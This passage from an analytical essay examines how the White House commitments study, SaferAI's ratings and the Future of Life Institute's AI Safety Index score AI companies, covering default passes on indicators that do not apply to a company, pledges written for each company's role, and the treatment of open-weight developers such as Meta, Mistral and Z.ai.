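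This is a good answer to the complaint that the criteria are too hard. If everyone scores low, a company can still learn where it stands and what to fix. But proportionality is a separate complaint. Cohere could accept that 100% is out of reach for every company and still object to being held to the same standard as OpenAI when its models pose less risk. The 51% figure doesn't settle this, because it combines the strengths of twelve very different companies. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear whether a practice that works for one would work for another.

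The comparison with aviation and nuclear power arguably supports the complaint. Safety requirements in those industries depend heavily on the hazard, so a gliding club doesn't need an airline's safety department, and a university research reactor doesn't need everything a power station does.

A better defence of the uniform criteria is that many of them concern conditional promises. A company can promise to stop development if a model becomes too dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, and this requires almost nothing of the company if its models never reach that point. Cohere got 0% for having no such policy, and neither the size of its business nor the weakness of its models excuses that. Small firms with weaker models can also set thresholds, at least in outline.

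This defence doesn't work for criteria that require measures now, such as an independent risk officer with staff, an internal audit department or regular tests by outsiders. These cost money even if the company's models are harmless. Many of these criteria are in governance, which makes up a quarter of the score. Size alone doesn't explain the governance results, since Google DeepMind got 11% and Magic 10%, but the cost is harder to justify for a company with little risk to manage.

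One way to avoid the problem is to grade only similar companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) applies the same governance criteria and weights to only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their scores range from 15% to 48%, and none of them can plausibly say that severe risks are not their responsibility. But limiting SaferAI's ratings in this way would have excluded G42, Magic and NVIDIA, along with useful examples that other companies could copy from them.

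SaferAI could keep all twelve companies and give each two scores, one for conditional promises and one for measures that should already be in place. The criteria for conditional promises could stay the same for everyone. A company could earn an exemption from the other criteria by publishing test results that show its models are far from dangerous, much as SaferAI already lets companies justify leaving out a risk. Cohere would probably still do badly on conditional promises, but its lack of an audit department would no longer count against it if it could show that its models were far from dangerous.

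## The White House commitments study: counting "not applicable" as fulfilled

In 2023, a year before Seoul, the White House obtained similar promises from a partly overlapping group of companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scored sixteen companies on those promises. It is the best-documented example of graders dealing with items that don't fit a company, because the researchers released a reason for each of their 480 scores. Readers can see which points a company earned and which it got because it didn't make the product in question. When the researchers noticed that an item didn't apply, they usually counted it as fulfilled.

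### Two versions of the pledge

Seven companies agreed to the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Ten of the sixteen are also Seoul signatories. The other six are Apple, Adobe, Palantir (data-analysis software), Salesforce (business software), Scale AI (training data and model testing) and Stability AI (image generators).

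Several of the promises resemble those made at Seoul. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and report what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

In the first version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier". It gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Most of the companies that joined in September were unlikely to build a model more powerful than all of these, so the July version would have required little of them.

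The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), fixed this by applying the promises to any model more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company". A company with a weak model therefore took on duties for its next, better one. The change did not solve the problem for companies that trained no models.

The new text also recognised that companies "have different responsibilities depending on their roles", and it qualified the list of dangers to test for with the words "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". But it never assigned any promise to a particular role, so anyone grading the companies had to work out which promises applied to which roles.

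### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. A company passed an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and failed otherwise. The scoring had no partial credit and no "not applicable" option, so every total is out of 30.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 passes), and Apple lowest, at 13.3% (four passes). The mean was 53.3%. Apple had signed five months before the cutoff, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before it.

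A fail means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a promise without documenting it, but argue that companies should give public proof because they made their promises so publicly.

Two of the researchers first scored every indicator separately, then all the researchers discussed the disputed cases and settled on a score. The first two had given the same score in 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6%, which the researchers call substantial agreement. But about half of the final scores were passes, so two people passing companies at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The actual result is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which is not very high for yes-or-no questions.

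Some of the final scores depended on fine distinctions. Anthropic and Inflection both passed an indicator on *bug bounties* (rewards for reporting flaws) with programmes that were closed or by invitation only. Cohere also had an invitation-only programme, but failed because it disclosed too little about the programme.

Uncertainty about how the commitments applied to each company was one of the main reasons for the initial disagreements. Other graders of AI companies face the same problem, but few have published figures on how often it causes careful readers to disagree.

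### Watermarks for companies with no images to mark

*Provenance* is information about where a picture or recording came from, such as a hidden watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. The commitment on provenance has four indicators:

- marking AI-generated audio
- marking AI-generated images and video
- providing a tool to check whether the company's own system made something
- working with other companies and standards bodies on a common technical framework

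Eight companies passed all four provenance indicators by default: Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. The recorded reason is that their flagship models do not generate audio or images. Largely as a result, provenance had the highest average of the eight commitments, 92.2%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in many cases companies satisfied these indicators "vacuously".

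The other eight companies do make such content. Six passed all four indicators, Stability AI passed three and Apple passed none, which makes 27 passes out of 32, or 84.4%. The paper gives 83.9%, which no whole number of passes out of 32 can produce. The difference probably comes from Amazon, whose Nova models did not generate audio, so it passed the audio indicator by default. Without that indicator, the eight companies have 26 passes out of 31, which is 83.9%. If so, the paper excluded the indicator from this percentage but counted it as a pass in Amazon's total.

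If the study had scored the eight companies without such models as failing, the average would have been 27 out of 64, or 42%. The same evidence gives an average provenance score of 92%, 84% or 42%, depending on how those companies are scored.

The 92% figure is defensible as a measure of how often companies visibly fell short of the promise. The White House asked them to mark content "created by any of their publicly available systems within scope", and a company that creates no such content has nothing to mark and adds no fake pictures to the world. But 84% is a better measure of whether companies that generate images label them. The 42% figure is the least useful, because it counts Anthropic's lack of an image generator the same as Apple's unlabelled images.

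The default pass is harder to justify for the fourth indicator. The companies pledged "more generally" to work with others on a technical framework, and a company whose models only write text can do that. The pledge includes the words "as appropriate", so a text-only company could argue that it had nothing useful to contribute. But the researchers could have checked whether any of the eight had taken part, and nothing in the recorded scores suggests that they checked.

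### Inflection's total under three rules

Inflection passed 11 of the 30 indicators, including the four on provenance that it passed by default. Its total depends heavily on what the grader does with those four:

| Treatment of the four provenance indicators | Calculation | Inflection's total |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes, as the study did | 11 out of 30 | 36.7% |
| Drop them | 7 out of 26 | 26.9% |
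| Count them as fails | 7 out of 30 | 23.3% |

Adobe also scored 36.7%, but its total is the same under all three rules because it earned its four provenance points. It founded a digital content-labelling coalition that has more than 1,500 members, and it built a public tool for checking the labels. Adobe and Inflection tie in the published totals, but Adobe leads by almost ten percentage points if the grader drops the inapplicable indicators.

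### Which products count

The exemption also depended on which of a company's products the researchers looked at. They excused NVIDIA because its flagship, Nemotron-4 340B, generates only text. The flagships they list for OpenAI (o1), Meta (Llama 3.3), Microsoft (Phi-4) and Apple are also language models, but the researchers scored these companies on their other products.

This did not change the totals of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which passed because they had labelling measures in place. Apple had said that it intended to label AI-generated images but gave no evidence that it had started. If the researchers had excused Apple on the same grounds as NVIDIA, its total would have doubled to 26.7%.

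Looking at Apple's other products was the better choice, because an unlabelled picture can mislead people whichever model produced it. But a grader who does this for one company should check every other company's whole product range before excusing that company.

### The missing ten points at Palantir

Three indicators cover the security of model weights: protecting them with specific security controls, detecting insider threats, and limiting access to only the staff who need it. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results.

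The released scores account for the whole difference. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each passed two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each passed one, for a total of 8 passes out of a possible 48, or 16.7%. Palantir received the remaining three passes by default, which raises the total to 11 out of 48, or 22.9%.

The recorded reason for excusing Palantir is that it "is not a frontier model developer to our knowledge". Yet the paper's text still lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored 0% on this commitment, and gives it a total of 36.7%, when its total with the three passes is 46.7%. The researchers don't explain the conflict. They may have changed their minds about Palantir and updated only some of the figures.

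The overall mean suggests they did intend to count the passes. The sixteen totals printed in the paper average only 52.5%. Raising Palantir to 46.7% brings the average to 53.1%, close to the reported 53.3%. One more indicator for one company would account for the remaining difference.

Palantir scored 36.7%, tying for second-to-last place with Adobe, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI. If protecting model weights had counted as fulfilled because Palantir had none to protect, its score would have been 46.7%. That would have put it ahead of Cohere, which trains its own models and scored zero for protecting them.

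The reason for the exemption is also too broad. Under the September wording, which Palantir signed, a company has to protect the weights of its next, more powerful model even if that model is far from the frontier. Whether this requirement applies to Palantir therefore depends on whether it trains models at all. The researchers chose a software platform to represent Palantir because the company generally doesn't train models.

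They also chose a product, Donovan, rather than a model to represent Scale AI. Donovan helps plan military and intelligence operations. Scale AI failed all three indicators on model weights. The two companies may well differ, since the researchers' notes refer to models that Scale AI has built, but the researchers don't explain why they exempted only one.

Consistently exempting companies without frontier models would have greatly changed the result. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is a rough guide to which companies build such models, and ten of the sixteen were not members. If all ten had passed by default, the average for weight security would have been 79%, turning the study's most alarming finding into one of its most reassuring without any change in what the companies did.

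Dropping the three indicators for Palantir alone would have been simpler. The average would then be 8 out of 45, or 18%, which is close to the figure in the abstract, and no company would get credit for security measures it didn't need.

A low average here still doesn't prove that security is poor. IBM and NVIDIA sell relevant security services to customers but don't clearly state that they use them on their own models, so both got zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing every detail of a security system could weaken it. They reply that at least one company managed to document each of the three measures, so the others could probably disclose more. (Meta's zero is a different problem, because it gives its weights away.)

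### Items that didn't fit and still counted as fails

The study didn't always count inapplicable indicators as fulfilled. Inflection passed one of the two indicators on third-party reporting because it had set up a trial bug bounty. It failed the other, on adding AI systems to an existing bounty programme, because it "did not have an existing bug bounty". Inflection lost a point for this, even though the study gave it four points because it had no image generator.

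The White House asked companies to set up a bounty, contest or prize for their AI systems "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", so the pledge didn't require both. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta each took the second option and got half marks. Giving full marks for either option would raise the average for this commitment from 34.4% to 50%.

Red-teaming raises a similar problem. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company's tests covered all the dangers listed in the pledge, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, and only Anthropic and OpenAI passed. That is a fair reading of the July text, so it is reasonable to fail Amazon, Google and Meta. But the companies that joined in September had promised to give attention to these dangers only "where relevant". Adobe and Stability AI also failed, though their flagship models generate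 images and they could reasonably say that self-replication was not relevant to them.

Cohere, IBM and NVIDIA published some safety results but failed the indicator on reporting safety evaluations because they hadn't reported on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft failed for the same reason with Phi-4, so this strict standard also affected the leading group.

The study graded companies without image generators too leniently on provenance, which raised their scores, but it graded some of them too strictly on red-teaming and bounties, which lowered their scores. These errors partly cancel out, but by different amounts for each company, so the totals are hard to interpret.

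### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored higher

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. They may have scored higher because they behaved better or because the pledge suited them better.

Good evidence supports the second explanation. All six members were among the seven companies that signed in July 2023, and the original text used models from four of them to define the frontier. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better matched the business practices of the first signatories. The seventh company, Inflection, scored only 36.7%, which suggests that signing early was not enough for a high score, but it is a poor test because it had lost much of its staff to Microsoft by the time it was scored.

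Companies also earned points directly for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. Two indicators measure whether a company shares information with other companies and whether it belongs to a forum that shares information about risks. All six Forum members passed both because of their membership. Removing these two indicators reduces the gap from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so they explain only a small part of it.

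Counting inapplicable indicators as passes instead made the two groups look more alike. The ten non-members got 31 of their 121 passes this way, while the six members got only 5 of 134. If a grader dropped all these indicators, the members would average about 74% and the non-members about 34%, a gap of around 40 points.

The released scores also show where the gap comes from:

| Commitment | Indicators | Forum members | Other companies |
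|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 67% | 17% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 83% | 33% |
| Model weight security | 3 | 44% | 10% |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 75% | 10% |
| Provenance | 4 | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 81% | 54% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 75% | 43% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 50% | 27% |

Third-party reporting is the best test of conduct, because any company that sells an AI product can pay people to report its flaws. All six members had either set up a bounty for their AI systems or added them to an existing one, but only two of the other ten, Adobe and Inflection, had done so. A poor fit between the commitment and the companies' businesses can't explain this difference. Salesforce had a bounty programme but never stated that its AI systems were covered.

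Almost every company can also report publicly, and the groups differ less on this measure. IBM and NVIDIA each passed six of the seven indicators, one more than Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. Companies outside the leading group can evidently document their models as well as those inside it, so the failure of some others to do so is harder to excuse.

The scores for weight security are more ambiguous. Apart from Palantir's default passes, no company outside the Forum earned any points. Some of these companies may have had little worth stealing, but Cohere, IBM, Inflection and NVIDIA all trained their own models, and the pledge covered each company's next major model.

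The gap probably reflects both how the companies behaved and how well the commitments fit them, with behavior accounting for a substantial part. Behavior includes what a company chooses to publish, since the researchers could observe nothing else. Large companies that build leading models face more questions from journalists and regulators, and may write more down as a result.

### Pledges written for a company's role

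Wang and colleagues recommend matching commitments to companies' roles by writing them either for individual companies or for one layer of the supply chain, the sequence of businesses that turn chips and data into models and then into products. A government that writes commitments by layer should state clearly which companies belong to each one. As an example of a promise that made little sense for some signatories, they cite protecting model weights at a company that largely doesn't develop models.

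They point to a precedent from 2024, when the White House obtained commitments on sexual images that people create or share without consent. Meta and Microsoft made different commitments because they run different kinds of platforms.

A uniform pledge can miss safety work that a company does for others. Scale AI's business includes red-teaming other developers' models, such as GPT-4 for OpenAI. It received no credit for this work under internal red-teaming or coverage of risks, because both indicators concern a company's tests of its own systems. A pledge written for testing companies could have committed Scale AI to explaining how it keeps its tests independent of the customers who pay for them. A pledge for Palantir could have covered how it chooses the models inside its software and what it does when one of them proves unsafe. Grading either company on such a promise would be much more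 informative than three default passes or three fails on weight security.

Tailoring would also mean that graders no longer decide whether a pledge applies to a company. If a pledge lists who must protect model weights, the listed companies can't avoid the duty by calling their models unimportant, and graders don't need to pass the rest by default. The September text made a start by acknowledging that roles differ, but without a list, any company could use that as an excuse, and graders had no way to check it.

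A company that negotiates its own promises will probably try to leave out the difficult ones, and the public would find it harder to notice a missing promise than a broken one. This is a good reason to prefer commitments for a whole layer, which are harder for a single company to weaken. Comparisons between companies would also become narrower. A reader could compare Cohere with OpenAI as model developers, but a single ranking that included both OpenAI and Palantir would mean even less than it does now.

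Many companies also have more than one role. Microsoft trains its own models and sells access to OpenAI's, so it would need both sets of promises. Wang and colleagues recommend company-specific commitments for such companies. Combining the standard promises for each role would be safer, because Microsoft couldn't negotiate an exemption from a duty that other developers had accepted.

Companies' roles also change, as Inflection's and 01.AI's did, so a pledge based on roles would need a rule for such changes. The simplest rule would require each company to publish its current roles once a year and to make the matching promises before it takes on a new role. Palantir, for example, would have to commit to protecting its model weights before it trained a large model.

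## Meta, Mistral and Zhipu: open-weight developers under criteria for closed models

Meta scored 0% on protecting model weights in the White House study, failing all three indicators, at a time when anyone could download its flagship model, Llama 3.3. That score mixes released weights, which Meta had no reason to guard against theft, with unreleased weights, which it had promised to protect. Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that it kept this promise.

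Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also publish the weights of their best models. Graders mostly write their criteria for closed models, which the developer can monitor, change or switch off. Some of these criteria apply equally well to open-weight models, but others don't make sense for them, and graders often leave out a few criteria that would matter a great deal for such models.

### Why a release is permanent

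After a developer publishes a model's weights, people download, modify and share copies. The developer can take down its download page, but it can't delete those copies or see how people use them. If it publishes a corrected version, users decide whether to install it, and someone planning an attack has no reason to. A licence that forbids harmful use won't stop a criminal either.

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it after release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can roll back a model worldwide, and that it did so in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release. A similar order could stop the developer of an open-weight model from offering it, but people who already had the weights could keep using them.

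Mistral presents this permanence as an advantage. *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, thinks companies can build cyber defences on an open-weight model without fearing that its developer will suddenly retire it. This benefits a bank or a hospital, but an attacker with a copy can also keep using the model.

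A developer can't take back a dangerous model once it has published the weights, but it can hold back a harmless one for a month and still release it. This is a good reason to expect more testing before an open release than before a closed one.

### Which criteria still apply

The table sorts some typical criteria by what happens to them when a developer publishes the weights.

| Criterion | Closed model | Model with published weights |
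|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Applies | Applies |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Applies | Applies |
| Clear responsibility, audits, protection for whistleblowers | Applies | Applies |
| Preventing theft of the weights | Applies for as long as the developer keeps the model | Applies until release |
| Monitoring use and banning abusers | Applies | Applies only to the developer's own service |
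| Withdrawing or correcting a model | Applies | Applies only to the developer's own service |
| Resistance to harmful fine-tuning | Matters mainly if the developer offers fine-tuning | Always matters |
| Tests of modified versions that others could make | Useful | Essential |

The first three rows are the same for everyone. Whether a model can help somebody make a weapon doesn't depend on how that person got the model, and a whistleblowing policy is no harder for an open-weight developer to adopt than for a closed one. Some closed developers already test versions of their models that refuse fewer harmful requests. This would be very informative before an open release, because anyone with a model's weights could try to make a similar version. Anthropic and Meta test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI used a version with fewer refusals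 in its cyberattack tests.

The next three rows lose most, but not all, of their purpose. Mistral launched its newest model, Mistral Large 4, as an online preview on October 6, 2026, and promised the weights for the end of the month. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026), dated October 29, reports their release. Mistral therefore had unreleased weights to protect during training and for the three weeks after the preview launched, and the Seoul commitment to protect weights covers only unreleased ones.

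Someone who steals an open-weight model before its release gains only a few weeks if the release goes ahead as planned. Security before release matters most when tests show that a model is too dangerous to publish, because withholding the model achieves little if somebody has already stolen it. Theft is a real concern for Mistral. According to the Future of Life Institute, hackers took 450 repositories containing the company's source code and training data earlier in 2026. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

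Monitoring and withdrawal still apply to the service that an open-weight developer runs alongside its downloads, but they do much less good there because a careful attacker will download the model instead.

*Fine-tuning*, in the last group, means training an existing model further on new examples. Businesses use it to adapt a model to their work, but others could use it to remove a model's refusals or teach it more about a dangerous subject. The obvious precaution is for the developer to fine-tune the model in these harmful ways before publishing the weights, then measure what the altered model can do. Meta's current framework comes close to requiring this. It requires safeguards to withstand the attacks that are realistic for the way Meta releases a model. For a model behind a service, that means skilled prompting, while for published weights it includes "modifying model behavior through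 continued training".

Neither the White House study nor SaferAI's ratings made this distinction in grading Meta. Wang and colleagues devoted three of their 30 indicators to weight security and none to fine-tuning, so Meta could lose points on security but could not earn any by testing altered versions of Llama. SaferAI scores *containment* (controlling who can access a model) as part of risk treatment, where Meta got 20%. It applied the same containment criteria to Meta, which was publishing its leading models when it wrote its first framework, and to Amazon, which was not. Both graders had good reason to assess how Meta protected a model before release, but they needed different criteria for the period after release.

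### How the AI Safety Index chooses and grades companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The institute looks for companies that have released the most capable models, or did so in the past and are still investing in new ones. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The Seoul Commitment Tracker instead starts from a list of signatories.

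For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute chose nine companies using a public model leaderboard from April 11, 2026. Seven of them, all but DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed at Seoul. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued research. Mistral was new, and the regional rule may have helped it qualify, since it is the only European company on the list. The other thirteen Seoul signatories, including Samsung and Cohere, don't appear.

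So a company can't avoid a grade by refusing to sign, as it can with the tracker.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators until June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then read it and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Within a domain the indicators have no fixed weights, so an expert who thinks an indicator is unfair to open-weight developers can ignore it. Readers can't tell whether anyone did, because individual grades are confidential.

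The table gives the overall results and three of the six domains:

| Company | Best model | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Closed | C (2.28) | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | C (2.01) | C | C | B- |
| Meta | Closed | D+ (1.32) | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Open | D- (0.88) | C- | D- | D |
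| Alibaba Cloud | Closed | D- (0.87) | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | Closed | F (0.65) | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Open | F (0.47) | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | Open | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its table gives a C, which fits the score better.)

All three companies that publish their best models are in the bottom five, but openness alone doesn't seem to explain their low grades. Z.ai, which publishes its best model, scored almost the same as Alibaba, which keeps its best model closed. Both got the same grade for current harms, the domain with the indicator that most disadvantages open weights. xAI, whose best model is also closed, got a failing grade.

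### Signing at Seoul made no visible difference

One of the ten indicators on information sharing records whether a company signed the Seoul commitments and whether it has published the promised framework. The Summer 2026 sheet has these entries:

| Company | Entry |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Meta | Signed; framework published and substantially implemented |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Signed; framework published, implementation in progress |
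| Z.ai, Mistral | Signed; framework not published |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not signed |

An earlier Future of Life Institute sheet, covering the same eight companies as the December 2025 edition, rated the framework from Zhipu (Z.ai) as published and in progress. That was probably a mistake, since neither METR nor SaferAI counted Zhipu among the companies that had published one. The correction matters because it changes Zhipu's result on this indicator from keeping the central Seoul promise to breaking it.

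The institute correctly lists DeepSeek and Alibaba as "Not signed", but doesn't specify how much this should count against them. It is more careful with another voluntary scheme, a reporting exercise set up by the G7 group of rich democracies, where it notes that the three Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country. The Seoul entry has no such note, although the organisers did approach some Chinese companies that didn't sign.

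The grades suggest that the experts gave little weight to the signature itself. Z.ai, which signed but didn't publish, and Alibaba, which never signed, both got a D for information sharing and a D- for safety frameworks. Mistral, which signed but didn't publish, and DeepSeek, which never signed, both got a D- and an F in those categories. Two pairs of companies are not much evidence, especially as the grades cover many other things. Still, the tracker rated companies that signed but didn't publish below those that never signed, and the index apparently doesn't.

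Experts gave the four companies without a framework a little credit for signing either the Seoul commitments or their Chinese counterpart. One expert dismissed these pledges as "generic and used only as a reference".

### Where the index treats published weights differently

The institute doesn't grade how well companies protect their weights from theft, because they rarely disclose enough for anyone to judge. This spares open-weight developers the problem Meta had in the White House study, but it also means that Anthropic and Google DeepMind get no credit for good security.

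The indicator "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning" has the opposite effect. It distinguishes fine-tuning on a company's own platform, where the company's safety filters stay on, from publishing the weights, which lets users change the model directly. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind begin "Frontier model weights protected", while those for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral record that the companies have released the weights of their frontier models, with "no tamper-resistant safeguards".

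The indicator describes a real danger but doesn't measure how carefully a developer handled it. No company on the sheet has safeguards that would survive determined fine-tuning, so the indicator only records whether the company published its weights. A developer that spent months testing altered versions of its model would get the same entry as one that did nothing. The institute also favors companies that disclose nothing about fine-tuning or releasing weights, because it treats their models as inaccessible.

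The entries for smaller models are also uneven. The sheet notes that Meta, xAI and Alibaba have published older or weaker models without tamper-resistant safeguards. It has no such note for OpenAI and Google, though they have published weaker models too (the gpt-oss and Gemma families). If the safeguards on those models can survive fine-tuning, the institute should explain how. Otherwise, it should add the same note to both companies' entries.

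Openness helps on one indicator, user privacy, which covers whether people can run a company's frontier model on their own computers, so that their data never reaches the developer. DeepSeek and Z.ai get a "yes". The fine-tuning indicator is in the same domain, current harms, so publishing a model's weights can count both for and against a company in the same grade.

Both effects are small compared with the rest of the evidence. If the experts had given Mistral a C (2.0 points) instead of an F for current harms, its overall score would have risen by at most a third of a point, to 0.66. Mistral would still have failed, because the lowest passing grade, a D-, begins at 0.7.

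To help the experts grade Chinese companies fairly, the institute gave them several pages on Chinese regulation and how it affects what companies publish. It provided nothing comparable on open weights. A page explaining which indicators change when a developer publishes its model would have taken little work, and would have made it easier to trust that the experts all allowed for open weights in the same way.

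### Why Mistral came last

Very little of the criticism of Mistral depends on its releasing open weights. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework and no governance structure. It also found no report of tests for biological, chemical or cyberattack capabilities in Mistral Large 3, the company's flagship model at the time. That model did much worse on safety benchmarks than most competing models. Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, and it hasn't published a specification of how its models should behave.

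The experts also objected to the attitude of Mistral's leaders, whom the institute calls the most dismissive of frontier risk among the nine companies. The chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has not softened since. Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'* that in September 2026 he described the American debate on AI safety as a cover for rivals' "negligence" and said Mistral would not slow down. Mensch may be right that some rivals have been careless, but that is irrelevant to whether Mistral has tested its own models.

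Mistral could have fixed nearly all of this and still published its weights. A developer can adopt a framework, report test results and name a person in charge whether its release is open or closed.

Mistral may have a confidential framework, since it has signed the European Union's code of practice. That would be to its credit, but it wouldn't fulfil its Seoul commitment.

The missing framework matters more with Large 4 than it did with earlier models. Mistral presents the model as competitive with the strongest open models, and as the best of them for some business uses, including cybersecurity. Ortiz reports that the company also compares it to the best closed models and considers it strong in both attack and defence. Mistral therefore can't easily argue that it has no frontier model and so falls outside the Seoul commitments. It is advertising a capability that most published frameworks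 treat as a severe risk, but it has no public threshold for how much of that capability would be too much to release.

The October preview could have served as a safety measure. While a model is available only through a service, its developer can watch how people misuse it and cancel the release of its weights if it finds something alarming. But Mistral announced the timing of that release on the first day of the preview. It could still have changed its plans, though it gave no public indication of what would make it do so.

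Mistral offers some protection to companies that use its models. *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a small open-weight *classifier*, a program that checks text and images for harmful content. A business that runs Large 4 for its customers could put such a filter in front of the model. This helps against accidents and casual abuse, so a grader might reasonably give Mistral some credit, but it doesn't help against somebody who runs the model without the filter.

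### Zhipu's mixed record

Z.ai got a D- overall, with Fs for risk assessment and governance. The Future of Life Institute attributes the overall grade largely to Chinese regulation, not to the company's own initiative. The experts criticised Z.ai for relying on government guidance about the most extreme risks, which the institute calls "complete passivity".

There is little evidence on its flagship model, GLM-5. Z.ai reported that the model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can find flaws in real software, but presented the score as an achievement and not as part of a risk assessment. The institute found no details of any tests for dangerous capabilities.

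In other respects Z.ai is more forthcoming than Mistral. It answered the institute's survey, unlike Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. The experts considered it more transparent than the other Chinese companies and gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team. Zhang Peng of Z.ai is the only one of the nine companies' chief executives to have signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

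Z.ai and Concordia AI produced their framework for open-weight developers in November 2026, too late for the summer grades. It addresses the dangers missing from the GLM-5 evidence, but only as general guidance. Z.ai could quickly turn that guidance into a commitment by announcing that it will follow the framework for its next model, naming whoever decides on the release, and publishing the test results. It would then have one of the few frameworks written for the way it releases models.

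### Meta no longer publishes its best model

Meta was the most prominent open-weight developer among the original signatories, but by June 2026 it had stopped publishing its best model. The Future of Life Institute lists the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark, as protected, and names Llama 4 Maverick as its latest open model. (Elsewhere in the same edition, the institute lists Meta's frontier weights as available for private hosting. This is probably left over from the Llama years.)

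Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Summer 2026 index. The experts credited it with a more detailed framework, more testing, and rewards for people who report catastrophic risks. Closing its best model doesn't seem to be the main reason for the rise. Closed weights should have helped its grade for current harms, but it got only a D-, partly because a jury had ordered it to pay $375 million in a case about child safety on its platforms.

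Meta's report on Muse Spark illustrates how the release method affects risk. Meta's framework has three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, and critical. Meta rated Muse Spark without safeguards as high for chemical and biological risks because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help somebody cause a catastrophe. With safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower and released the model.

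For these dangers, the framework mentions training a model to refuse and adding separate systems that block harmful answers. Anyone with the weights could leave out the blocking systems and try to train away the refusals. Unless Meta finds safeguards that still work after this, its own rules seem to forbid publishing Muse Spark's weights. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the model closed, so the rules may not be why it did.

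Meta's change of course also shows that "open-weight developer" is a poor label for grading. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba all publish the weights of some models and keep their best ones closed. A grader should apply the criteria for open weights to each model whose weights a company publishes, regardless of how the company releases its other models. The index mainly covers flagship models, so it contains little about how OpenAI tested gpt-oss or how Google tested Gemma.

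### The argument for one standard of risk

An attack is just as harmful whether the attacker downloaded the model or paid for a subscription, so a level of risk that is unacceptable for OpenAI should also be unacceptable for Mistral. The Future of Life Institute takes this view and uses absolute standards in its grading scales.

Meta's framework suggests an answer if open-weight developers object that they can't meet a standard that assumes control over users. It uses the same risk levels for every type of release and varies only the attacks that the safeguards must resist. Under this rule, a developer can publish a model that stays harmless after hostile fine-tuning. If a model fails only when its weights are public, the danger comes from the release, so the model should fail.

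Developers can also reduce risk without keeping the model hosted. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, publish a smaller model, or start with a hosted preview and use what they learn to decide on a full release. None of these is as flexible as being able to switch a model off. These measures may not be enough for a sufficiently capable model, in which case a common standard would require the developer to keep it closed.

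A more difficult objection is that publishing a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available for download. This is stronger than the similar argument about closed models, because the existing model has no account checks or monitoring to get around. It could excuse many releases by companies that trail the best open models, but not a release that surpasses those models, as Mistral claims to have done in cybersecurity. A published model can't be recalled, so each such release permanently raises the baseline for the next company that uses the argument.

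### What criteria for hosted services leave out

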